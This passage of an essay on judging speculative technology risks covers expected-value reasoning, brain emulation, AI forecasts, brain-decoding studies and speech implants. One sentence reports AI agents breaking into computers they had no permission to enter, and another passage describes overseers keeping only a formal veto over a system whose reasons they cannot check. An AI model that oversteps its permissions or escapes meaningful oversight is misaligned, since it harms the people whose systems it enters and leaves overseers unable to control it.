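On the official's figures, the AI disaster is a hundred times less likely than the implant failures but has fifty times the expected loss. Roache is right that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore a disaster. The two safeguards come out equal only because the one against the AI disaster would prevent such a small share of its expected loss.

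Suppose one analyst gives a 0.1 per cent probability to a scenario that would harm 500,000 people, and a colleague gives it one in ten million. The expected number of people harmed is 500 on the first estimate and 0.05 on the second. If neither has any evidence for their probability, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one result over the other, however carefully they estimated the harm.

The official can sometimes avoid the problem by first working out how high the chance of disaster must be for the AI safeguard to be the better choice. If she has judged the safeguard's effect correctly, the chance must be above 0.1 per cent. She can then ask whether there is any evidence that it is, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If a safeguard is so cheap that it would be worth having even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, she may not need a better estimate.

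The calculation also fails when there is no limit to how large the imagined harm can be. King and colleagues use the term "Doomsday Argument" for the principle that people must prohibit anything with a non-zero chance of causing an immense catastrophe. Their example is a new chemical that might start a chain reaction and destroy the ozone layer. If the chance of that is one in a trillion, and ten thousand trillion people could live in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 lives for each new chemical, which seems to justify a ban on new chemicals. But there is also a non-zero chance that a banned chemical would have stopped a pandemic that kills everyone. Without evidence that one of these outcomes is more likely than the other, the same reasoning supports both banning new chemicals and allowing them.

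King and colleagues had a simpler answer to the case of the trapped child. If several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers, it is reasonable to begin where success is most likely. They also objected to Roache's use of antibiotic resistance as an example of a future problem that deserves attention now, because resistant bacteria were already killing patients. But they accepted that some improbable futures deserve attention, and that ethicists have to weigh them against present problems. This position seems right, though most of the difficulty is in deciding how to weigh them.

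### Exploring a future without predicting it

The calculation assumes that people discuss a scenario because it might come true. In work from 2010 onwards, the philosopher Armin Grunwald gave a different reason, which was to examine what visions of future technology mean and what they imply about human beings. He called this inquiry "explorative philosophy" and distinguished it from applied ethics, which advises people what to do and therefore needs reliable knowledge of consequences. He accepted speculation as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge supports it.

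An author following Grunwald would label each part of a scenario. "Surgeons can place electrodes in the cortex" is established, "Implants will have a million electrodes" is an extrapolation, and "Two people will share a thought" is an assumption made for the sake of argument. A reader can then see that a conclusion about shared thoughts cannot justify a law this year. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* similarly recommends that authors base speculation on solid science and say openly that it is speculation.

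In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) answered Nordmann's later and broader claim that responsible innovation does not need anticipation. Urueña shared many of Nordmann's worries, including that talk about the future can create an illusion of control. But he thought Nordmann had defined anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Anticipation can also mean questioning how plausible and desirable a vision of the future is, and who is promoting it. For instance, patients, engineers and investors could question a company's plan for consumer implants without assuming that the implants will ever arrive. This is close to the reality check Nordmann and Rip wanted, so the two sides disagree less about practice than the titles of their papers suggest.

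Early ethical work can also be useful when the forecast behind it is wrong. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor would use a battery of genetic tests to prescribe preventive drugs. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. The project had spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues credit such work with helping to produce suitable guidelines and legislation. This work concerned identifiable practices, such as how employers and insurers use genetic information, whereas work on immortality or grey goo had no comparable practice to regulate.

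Brey (2012) explains that during basic research, scientists may not yet know what devices will result, so claims about the devices' effects on society may be wholly speculative. Once engineers are developing a particular device, there is a specific design to examine.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, in enough detail to behave as that brain would and for the same reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then.

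They kept the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the outputs of a brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

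Emulating a brain takes a map of its wiring, recordings of how its cells behave, and a computer model that fits both. Progress on these three has been uneven.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps, female brain and male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
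| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, during medical care | Very simplified, as tests of computing capacity |

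Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Researchers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map of 1986 and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Reducing the total to $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall another 8,600-fold, compared with 165-fold over the past forty years. The images would also fill at least two billion terabytes before compression. People do at least know how to reduce the costs of mapping and the storage it requires.

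Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because researchers can take as long as they like to map dead tissue but have to record from a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. They also don't know which biological details matter, for instance whether a faithful model needs to include the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits.

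Emulating a human brain is still speculative. It breaks no known law of nature, but it requires a step that nobody can explain. Emulating a worm or fly is less speculative because researchers can map, record and disturb the same small nervous system until a model predicts what it will do.

Two events in 2026 brought emulation of a fly's brain closer, but also made it seem much closer than it is. In March, Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. The model cannot learn or form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September, researchers released a map of all 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, as reported in WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Programmers quickly connected the map to video games, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's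 *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* said they had made it run Doom.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked. Most of the ones whose source he could find did not cover the full path from sensation to movement. The "fly" that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, made little use of what it saw and could not play other tracks. One Reddit user had already worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these models are not conscious. He provides good evidence about what the programs do, but no test can directly settle whether they are conscious.

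On Nordmann's view, debating the legal rights of uploaded people now would be a waste of effort. Someone who agrees with Roache could answer that a computer might one day run millions of copies of a mind that suffers. The possible harm is very large, but anyone calculating the expected harm would have to invent the probability that human emulation will ever work and the probability that an emulation can feel. The result therefore can't be used to divide a research budget, though inexpensive precautions could still be reasonable.

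The diary example suggests a nearer-term problem. A company that kept everything a patient said through a speech implant could already train a language model to imitate that patient, without any emulation. Relatives might want the imitation after the patient's death, or a fraudster might use it to deceive them. Consent to such copying is the kind of gradual, unspectacular issue that Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists were missing.

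### AI far beyond human ability

Nordmann's treatment of AI has held up less well. In 2007 there was little evidence that human-level machines would arrive within fifty years, beyond Bostrom's remark that nobody had ruled them out. Today there are measured trends in what AI models can do, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 rests on evidence that critics can dispute. Nordmann was right that Bostrom's argument was weak, but its conclusion could still be true. Anyone who stopped thinking about advanced AI because the argument was weak would have lost almost twenty years of preparation.

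Nordmann's own method would not have required that. He suggested that people can tell a reasonable extrapolation from an incredible one by checking whether the vision behind it is used to justify research that someone is now funding. Large companies now spend heavily on trying to build AI beyond human ability, so by this test their vision deserves scrutiny, whether or not it succeeds. The test is better for choosing which promises to examine than which to believe, since investors also fund things that fail.

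Foreshortening remains common in arguments about what happens next. "If superintelligent AI is possible, a hostile power may build it first, so anyone who slows our laboratories endangers the country" has the same structure as the argument about ageing. It skips the questions of whether the AI is coming soon, whether the rival can build it and whether the country could control its own version. An argument for an immediate worldwide ban can skip just as much if it treats loss of control as certain. Nordmann criticised both opponents and promoters of a technology for this kind of reasoning.

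Many people who fear an AI catastrophe put its chance at several per cent, so the usual calculations about unlikely disasters also work differently here. There is still no record of past cases from which to calculate that figure, and informed people disagree widely about it. An official can use the threshold method, asking which safeguards would be worth having across most of the range of estimates. Being able to shut down an AI agent quickly is one, because it also helps with ordinary mistakes.

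### How the objections have aged

| Claim in 2006–07 | Nordmann's response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BCIs may match natural speech by 2020 | No existing trend leads to communicating thought | One man averages 56 words a minute by trying to speak |
| Machines that read minds threaten privacy | Brain stimulation deserves attention first | Decoding of inner speech is still in laboratories |
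| Research may end ageing, so people must support it | A remote possibility cannot create a duty | No treatment stops ageing |
| Human-level AI within fifty years deserves consideration | Lack of disproof is not evidence | Many informed forecasters expect it well before then |

Nordmann's reasoning about thought-reading has held up better than his expectations. He doubted that a thought was a physical object that a machine could find in one person's brain. The speech implant avoids that problem by decoding the sounds its user is trying to make. Engineers have therefore achieved much of the practical goal without solving the philosophical puzzle. An assessor who finds that one approach won't work should check whether another could produce the same harm or benefit.

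Nordmann also predicted that devices worn on the hand would improve long before healthy people wanted a brain implant, and that this would ruin the market for such implants. So far he has been right. Facebook, for example, moved from typing by thought to a wristband.

His objection about credulity has held up best, because it requires evidence without assuming what the evidence will show. The objection about scarce attention is sound in principle, but nobody has measured how much attention speculative work takes from other problems. A blanket rule against speculation would have been wrong for AI and right for ageing, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2007.

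### Proper uses of a speculative scenario

Nordmann did not reject all imaginary cases. Philosophers have long used them, as Descartes did with his demon who deceives the senses, and Nordmann thinks they learn from such cases without believing them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

One proper use of speculative scenarios is to clarify concepts, which they can do even if they never come true. Thinking about brain emulation forces people to distinguish copying someone's behaviour from copying its causes. That distinction also helps when a company claims to have made a "digital twin" of a patient. Superintelligence raises the question of what "human control" means when nobody can check the machine's reasons. An overseer who approves every recommendation because she can't follow any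 of them has a formal veto but little control, and this can already happen with a much less capable system.

Scenarios can also draw attention to present choices that would be hard to reverse. Once researchers publish a detailed map of a person's brain, they cannot withdraw the copies that others have made. Today's human samples are far too small for anyone to be emulated from them, but stored tissue can outlast its donor, so researchers could ask on the consent form whether the donor would permit a simulation. The question takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including even if emulation is very unlikely. Similarly, an AI developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them. A power company that lets AI run its network can switch back only while it still employs people who know how to run the network by hand.

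Finally, a scenario can suggest early signs to watch for. For emulation, one sign would be a model of a fly that correctly predicts how the living animal responds when researchers activate neurons in ways not used to build the model. Stronger signs would be a model that learns as the animal does, and then the same result in a mouse. For AI, a sign would be a model trained mainly on software and mathematics that outperforms experts in diplomacy or surgical planning without much new data from those fields. That would weaken the objection that skill at AI research may not carry over to other work.

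The list should include signs that would count against the scenario. If researchers had complete wiring maps and good recordings of many flies, and after ten years their models still failed to predict what a fly does next, human emulation would look more remote. People who write down such a result in advance will find it harder to explain away.

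## Errors that come from mixing time bands

Many mistakes about risk come from using evidence about one time band to draw conclusions about another. For example, people treat a scan that worked on three volunteers as evidence that a machine can read anyone's mind, or use a doubtful forecast about 2060 as a reason to ignore a headset already on sale. This section separates six such errors because some exaggerate a risk and others hide it.

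| Error | Faulty inference | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a laboratory result as a product | It worked in a study, so people can use it | Inflates risk |
| Overlooking a present harm | The real danger lies ahead, so today's devices can wait | Hides risk |
| Dismissing a whole subject | One claim about it is far-fetched, so the rest are too | Hides risk |
| Giving a chain of developments one date | The first step is likely by 2051, so the last one is | Inflates risk |
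| Borrowing another field's pace | AI improves quickly, so implants will, or the reverse | Inflates the risk from implants, hides the risk from AI |
| Keeping an old classification | It was remote when we last checked | Hides risk if the technology has advanced, inflates it if progress has stalled |

### Reporting a laboratory result as a product

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin produced continuous text from fMRI scans, without surgery. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes how the team scanned three people as they listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, then built a separate decoder for each person. In each decoder, a language model proposed wordings, another model predicted how that person's brain would respond to each, and the software kept the wordings whose predicted responses best matched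 the scan.

The decoder's text came close to the intended meaning about half the time, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is right, but the speaker and the fact are wrong, which would matter a great deal in a police interview. The researchers could also use the output to identify which of five short stories a participant was imagining telling, but that is much easier than transcribing an unknown thought.

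The decoder also worked only if its subject cooperated. A decoder trained on one person produced gibberish when used on another, and participants could block the one trained on them by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. It required an fMRI scanner, so nobody could use it outside a laboratory.

Vox's headline about this study began "Mind-Reading Technology Has Arrived". Sankaran and Chiong (2026) object in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that the headline presents an early research programme as an established fact. By referring to "your thoughts", it also makes every reader a possible target, although the intended users are the few people who cannot speak. BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind* went further, calling a machine that reads thoughts "more science than science fiction".

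Two years later Tang and Huth had greatly reduced the training time. They built decoders from 10 hours of scans for each of a few reference participants, then adapted them to new people who spent 70 minutes in a scanner listening to stories or watching silent Pixar films. The decoders were only slightly less accurate for the new people. Live Science overstated this real advance in a headline about an AI decoder that could read people's thoughts after "just a quick brain scan". Seventy minutes is not a quick scan, and the researchers tested the decoder on a story that participants were hearing, not on their private thoughts.

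The same error appears in headlines about image reconstruction. *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About* (Landymore, 2026) and *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel* (Jeffay, 2026) both describe software from the Weizmann Institute that reconstructs photographs people were looking at in a scanner. The software used a public collection of scans from eight people. Blizovsky (2026), writing more carefully for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reported that one hour of scans from a new person gave results similar to those of older methods trained on 40 hours, but only after the software had learned from other people's brains. He also noted that the experiments do not show that the software can read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. An image generator draws the final picture, so a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than from the brain.

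Headlines can mislead even when a study does turn brain activity into text. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that "text" may mean a choice from a list of candidates, a word-for-word transcript or a reconstruction of the general meaning. Several recent studies used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* tested single words that people read or heard. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that healthy volunteers typed sentences they had memorised. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) ranked candidate words by how well they fitted the recording.

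| Study | What participants did | Kind of output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Huth and colleagues, 2023 | Heard stories | General meaning | Close about half the time |
| *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* | Read or heard sentences | Choice from 50 words | Right 20% of the time (2% by chance) |
| Meta's typing study | Typed memorised sentences | Transcript | 29% of characters wrong |
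| Yang and Duan | Heard speech | Ten best guesses at a word | Right word among them 64% of the time |

These percentages cannot be compared directly. The 64 per cent figure, which looks the best, is for a system that lists ten words without choosing one. In an earlier study, a system using an implant chose the right word from 50 options 39.5 per cent of the time, about twice the MEG result.

A portable device that decodes continuous language without surgery therefore belongs in the twenty-five-year band at the earliest. In 2023, Huth hoped to switch to shining light through the skull, as Facebook had tried, although the images would be less detailed. Ultrasound is another candidate, but *Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex* (2026) found that the ultrasound signal through the bone at the temple would be far weaker than the fMRI signal.

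To avoid the error, a writer can report what participants did, what equipment they used and what kind of output the researchers scored. Sankaran and Chiong suggest that journalists also ask which brain regions the signals came from, whether the decoder picks up signals the person did not mean to communicate, and whether disabled people helped design it. These are good questions about privacy and usefulness. To place the technology in a time band, a journalist would also have to ask whether anyone outside a study has used it.

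### Overlooking a present harm

Even if mind reading is the worst danger from brain technology and is far off, it doesn't follow that people's minds are private for now. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of mental privacy, which concerns the content of a person's current thoughts and feelings, from a broad sense, which also covers statistical inferences about someone's traits, health or alertness. Those inferences need no decoding. An employer could dismiss a driver because a headset scored him as inattentive, without anyone learning what he was thinking.

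Ienca finds this gap even in the careful work of Sankaran and Chiong. They argue that implants pose less of a threat when they read signals from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles, because those signals usually appear when someone is trying to speak, whereas signals related to meaning also appear when a person watches a film or thinks privately. But even if the software never decoded a sentence, recordings from the area that controls the speech muscles could also reveal that a patient's disease is getting worse, which an insurer might find more useful than what the patient said.

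The same complaint arose over AI in 2023, when the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, objected in an open letter to the prime minister that the agenda concentrated on remote, existential risks while AI was already affecting people's jobs and rights. The declaration that governments signed at the summit did mention bias and privacy, so the dispute was over how much time each problem got and who was invited to discuss it.

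Leaving a present harm out of an assessment is an error, whether or not debate about the future caused the omission. The headline experiments found little sign that discussing catastrophe distracts people from present harms, so assessors can keep discussing it and guard against omissions by completing the "in use now" band first. For brain technology, that means listing the headsets, stimulators and police tests already in use, and the decisions that others base on them.

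### Dismissing a whole subject

People can also reject a far-fetched claim for good reasons and then dismiss related concerns along with it. A well-known example is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He may have been right that evil superintelligence was not close. But the research he was dismissing also covers how to keep a capable system within its instructions, which became an everyday problem once AI agents began breaking into computers they had no permission to enter.

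Brain scanning is a less obvious case. When Tang's study appeared, a scientist told the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with expert comment, that there was "likely a very long way to go" before people needed to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts. The study had only three participants, each decoder needed 16 hours of recordings and the output was often wrong. These limits are good reasons to doubt that a scanner could transcribe an unwilling person's thoughts, but they are much weaker evidence against other risks from scanners.

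*Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex* compared two tasks, using brain recordings from three people who had each heard about 15 hours of stories. The first was decoding, which meant working out the words from the scan. The second was verification, which meant judging whether the scan matched a given passage, for instance by predicting the brain's response to that passage and comparing the prediction with the scan. Verification required far less training data than decoding and worked with a much weaker signal.

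An interrogator who already has a passage in mind needs only a system that can check whether a person's brain activity matches it. Indian police attempt this kind of check when they play phrases about a crime to a suspect. The new result means that the long training times reported in 2023 protect people less than they appeared to. But it concerns speech that people were hearing at the time, so it doesn't show that a scanner can detect a memory of a crime.

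Stanford's Emerging Technology Review is right that headlines about mind-reading chips are closer to science fiction than to current science. But a legislator who considered only that point would overlook the verifier and the workplace headset. A good medical purpose is not a reason to drop the subject either, because, as *Promises but Also Perils* argues, a research programme's aim cannot by itself determine how others will use its tools.

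To correct this error, an assessor can split the subject into separate claims and reject only those that fail. For example, a scanner cannot transcribe a stranger's thoughts today, but laboratory tests have already shown that it can help to check whether a cooperative person is hearing a known story.

### Giving a chain of developments one date

GESDA forecasts that implants with millions of electrodes will treat memory loss and psychosis within twenty-five years. That single date covers at least three developments. Engineers have to place the electrodes safely, researchers have to learn which activity to change, and trials have to show that patients benefit. An engineer who is fairly confident about the electrodes may give the date when the hardware will be ready as the date for the treatment.

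Suppose, with invented figures, that these steps have chances of 60, 50 and 40 per cent of succeeding by 2051. If they are independent, meaning that success in one makes no difference to the others, the chance of all three is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12 per cent. Someone who remembers only the 60 per cent would overstate the chance of the treatment fivefold.

Steps in real technologies are rarely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that better AI speeds up all brain research. If it does, the three steps have chances of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and if it doesn't, they have chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Each step still averages 60, 50 and 40 per cent. But the chance of all three is now

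0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.255

which is more than twice as high. Steps can also get in each other's way, as when an expensive electrode programme takes money from the research on psychosis.

| How the steps are related | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| Success with the electrodes cuts the chance of the second step to 30%, and the third is unaffected | 7% |
| Independent | 12% |
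| Better AI may speed up all three | 25.5% |
| The third step succeeds only when the other two do | 40% |

The whole chain can be at most 40 per cent likely, because it cannot be more likely than its least likely step. Its probability is zero if the three steps never all succeed.

People often misunderstand figures like the one in the last row of the table. An assessor has to ask whether a doctor who gives the treatment a 40 per cent chance of passing its trials by 2051 has already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds the implant. If she has, the chance of the whole chain is 40 per cent, and multiplying by the other figures would count the same obstacles twice and hide most of the risk. If she means 40 per cent assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplication is correct, provided that the figure for the second step also assumes success in the first.

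Adding up the median times for successive steps can also underestimate how long the whole sequence will take. Suppose each of three steps has an even chance of finishing within five years of the step before it, with a constant hazard rate. The three periods add up to fifteen years, but the chance that all three steps have finished by then is only about one in three. It reaches 50 per cent after about nineteen years, because a step can finish at most five years early but can run decades late.

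The four AI results that surprised forecasters in the 2022 tournament probably shared a cause, which suggests that AI milestones can be strongly dependent on one another. Anyone who multiplies the chances of several milestones as if they were independent will probably underestimate the chance that all of them happen.

Giving a technology a single arrival date also leaves out harms that could occur earlier. Yang and colleagues outline five stages of brain-to-language technology: commands, language, meaning, whole scenarios and a two-way exchange of thoughts. A thief could steal a patient's conversations at the second stage even if the fifth never arrived. Each stage therefore needs its own probability, date and list of harms.

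### Borrowing another field's pace

Brain decoders now rely mostly on AI models, but decoding may not improve as fast as AI does. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) suspected that Tang's method had been held back by its old, small language model rather than by noise in the scans, and they tested this in *The Capacity of Thought*.

The first change was to replace the model that proposes words with one about three times as large. One participant's average score then rose from 0.140 to 0.144, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the output matches the original wording. The headline improvement of 11 per cent, from 0.134 to 0.149, came mostly from using more of each brain image and choosing the better set-up for each test story.

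They then connected the scans to a much newer model, Llama 3.2. It picked the correct next word in a story from 100 candidates 43 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. The score stayed at about 43 per cent when the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, so the model was predicting from the preceding words and the scans added nothing.

This failure is especially misleading because a better language model produces more fluent text from the same poor signal. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) found a similar problem in a decoder trained only to predict language, which beat chance on an empty recording by choosing common words. The best results for imagined speech also relied more on the language model than the best results for heard speech did. The output is therefore least trustworthy as evidence of what a person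 thought when the speech is imagined, which is the case that worries people most.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared how well models of different sizes predicted brain activity. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did about as well as models with 7 or 14 billion. Better AI has still helped in other ways, such as by reducing the hours of scanning a new person needs, but it cannot recover information the scanner never recorded.

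People also make the opposite mistake and expect AI software to spread as slowly as physical machines. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that nearly all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to become widely used than people imagine. He pointed out that factories and aircraft stay in service for decades. This was a good argument about robots, but ChatGPT ran in a web browser on computers people already had. In November 2023, a year after releasing it, OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users.

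An assessor can choose a pace by identifying the step that takes longest and looking at how quickly that step has changed. For an implant, that step is usually surgery and follow-up, and for a scanner it is improving the signal. For a chatbot, it may be just the company's decision to release it. A single product can need two paces. The decoder inside a speech implant can improve in months, so an assessor who applies the slow pace of surgery to the whole device will miss new privacy risks for people who already have the implant.

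### Keeping an old classification

In late 2024, AI researchers said that AI would probably not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by 2051, so an official could reasonably have listed that capability as remote in her risk register. If she still listed it as remote after AI solved such a problem in 2026, her error would be failing to update the register, not the original judgement.

AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 came much sooner than most forecasters had expected. This was a good reason to reconsider how soon AI could do research-level mathematics, though it did not prove that this was close, since Olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours rather than years.

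Brain decoding changed in a similar way. In 2023 NIH reported that a decoder "could only work for the person on whom it was trained". This was true of that decoder, but it reads like a lasting limit. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) then described how to transfer a decoder between people. *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), the university's February 2025 announcement of the journal version, gave the new training time as one hour instead of 16. A privacy policy written in 2023 that relied on the old limit would have been out of date within about a year.

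Other limits from 2023 still hold. The method needs an fMRI scanner, and the new person has to lie still and pay attention for over an hour. The update should therefore remove only one safeguard from the list. Moving all of brain decoding to an earlier band because one safeguard is gone would repeat the mistake of treating a subject as a single claim.

An outdated classification overstates the risk of a technology that has stalled. Facebook dropped its thought-typing headset in 2021, so anyone still preparing for it in 2022 was guarding against a product that was no longer in development.

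A register can prevent this if each entry states why it was placed in its band and what result would overturn that placement. If an entry reads "Remote, because decoders do not transfer between people", a later reader knows to check whether decoders now transfer, which "remote" alone would not make clear. A survey of AI can be obsolete in under two years, so an annual review is probably too slow, and a review triggered by an event such as a surprising test result works better than one on a fixed date.

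### How common are these errors?

Nobody seems to have counted all six errors in a representative sample of risk assessments. Ienca writes that a crude equation of decoding with mind reading dominates journalists' coverage, and Stanford's review attributes a stream of overhyped claims to public interest that far exceeds the science. Both are informed impressions without figures. The headlines quoted above show that the error occurs, but bad headlines are easy to find, so these examples don't show how common it is.

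The best related count comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. Among releases about animal studies, 36 per cent exaggerated what the results meant for humans. When a release did so, 86 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it did not. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news stories, but much of it was already in the releases.

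Brain decoding partly fits that pattern. UT Austin News clearly stated that the 2023 decoder was impractical outside the laboratory, yet its headline was about revealing "stories in people's minds". In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated written descriptions of scenes from people's brain activity. He called his method an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction, but the name he gave it suggests otherwise.

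In the experiment on chains of developments, professional forecasters rated a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts. This shows that experts can make the mistake, but not how often they make it in published assessments. The forecasting tournament shows that many informed people expected too little of AI, but not whether they assumed AI would advance at the pace of another field, kept an old belief or made some other error.

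Researchers could count these errors directly in a random sample of official risk assessments and news stories. Two readers would independently mark the time band of each conclusion and of the evidence behind it, and the researchers would report how often the two bands differ and in which direction. Errors that hide a risk would be harder to count than errors that inflate one, because the readers would have to notice what an assessment had left out.

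## Fitting rules and safeguards to each band: the case of speech-decoding implants

Sorting claims into time bands is useful only if officials act differently in each band. Implants that turn attempted or imagined speech into words are a good test case. A few patients in trials already talk with them, while lawmakers argue about what later versions might reveal. The basic device is the same in every band, but the claims about it, the people at risk and the rules that would help them differ.

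### What the implants can decode so far

A speech implant records from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, and its decoder turns the signals into words. Very few people have tested such systems. The 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases, and some of those people controlled a cursor instead of speaking.

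Accuracy has improved quickly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman with ALS could produce 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, but the system got 23.8 per cent of her words wrong. A year later, a team working with the man who now uses his implant at home reported an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

His more recent results depend on how he speaks. When he voiced sentences from a screen, Card and colleagues measured more than 99 per cent accuracy at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Advertising the implant as having "99 per cent accuracy at 50 words a minute" would combine the best figures from two different tests.

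Neuralink is running a speech trial called VOICE. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS, demonstrated the system in March 2026. By September the trial had a third participant, according to *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026). In October the company announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink had not published a full paper or disclosed what task the participant was doing, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

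A word error rate can make a system look better than it feels to use, because one wrong word can spoil a sentence. If errors are independent,

chance of a perfect sentence = (1 − word error rate)^(number of words)

The last column of the table applies this to ten-word sentences. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. The last two rows come from an experiment on imagined speech by Erin Kunz and colleagues.

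| Test | People | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong | Perfect ten-word sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, attempted speech | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 7% |
| Card and colleagues, voiced | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% | Over 90% |
| Card and colleagues, mouthed | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | 70% |
| Neuralink, task undisclosed | 1 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | 55% |
| Kunz and colleagues, imagined | 3 | 50 | – | 14–33% | 2–22% |
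| Kunz and colleagues, imagined | 2 | 125,000 | – | 26–54% | 5% or less |

Paradromics, the other company with a speech trial in the United States, implanted its first participant in June 2026. Paradromics says she now sends text messages and makes phone calls with the device. It has publicised sentences that came out exactly as she intended, but a few chosen examples are poor evidence of the usual error rate.

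### Can an implant pick up private speech?

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including the man in Card and colleagues' study. In the first experiment, participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them or read them silently. The researchers then used software to identify each word from the brain signals. Random guessing would be correct 14 per cent of the time. For one woman, the software correctly identified 98 per cent of the words she tried to say aloud and 73 per cent of those she imagined saying.

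An imagined word produced a weaker version of the pattern for the same word when spoken. One way to picture this is to treat each recording as a point on a map. The seven attempted words form a constellation, and the seven imagined words form a smaller copy of it, shifted to one side. Kunz and colleagues call the direction of the shift the "motor-intent" dimension:

motor-intent direction = average pattern for attempted words − average pattern for imagined words

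A decoder can use a signal's position along this direction to estimate whether someone is trying to speak. The shift also appeared in a man who could move only his eyes, so it does not depend on visible movement.

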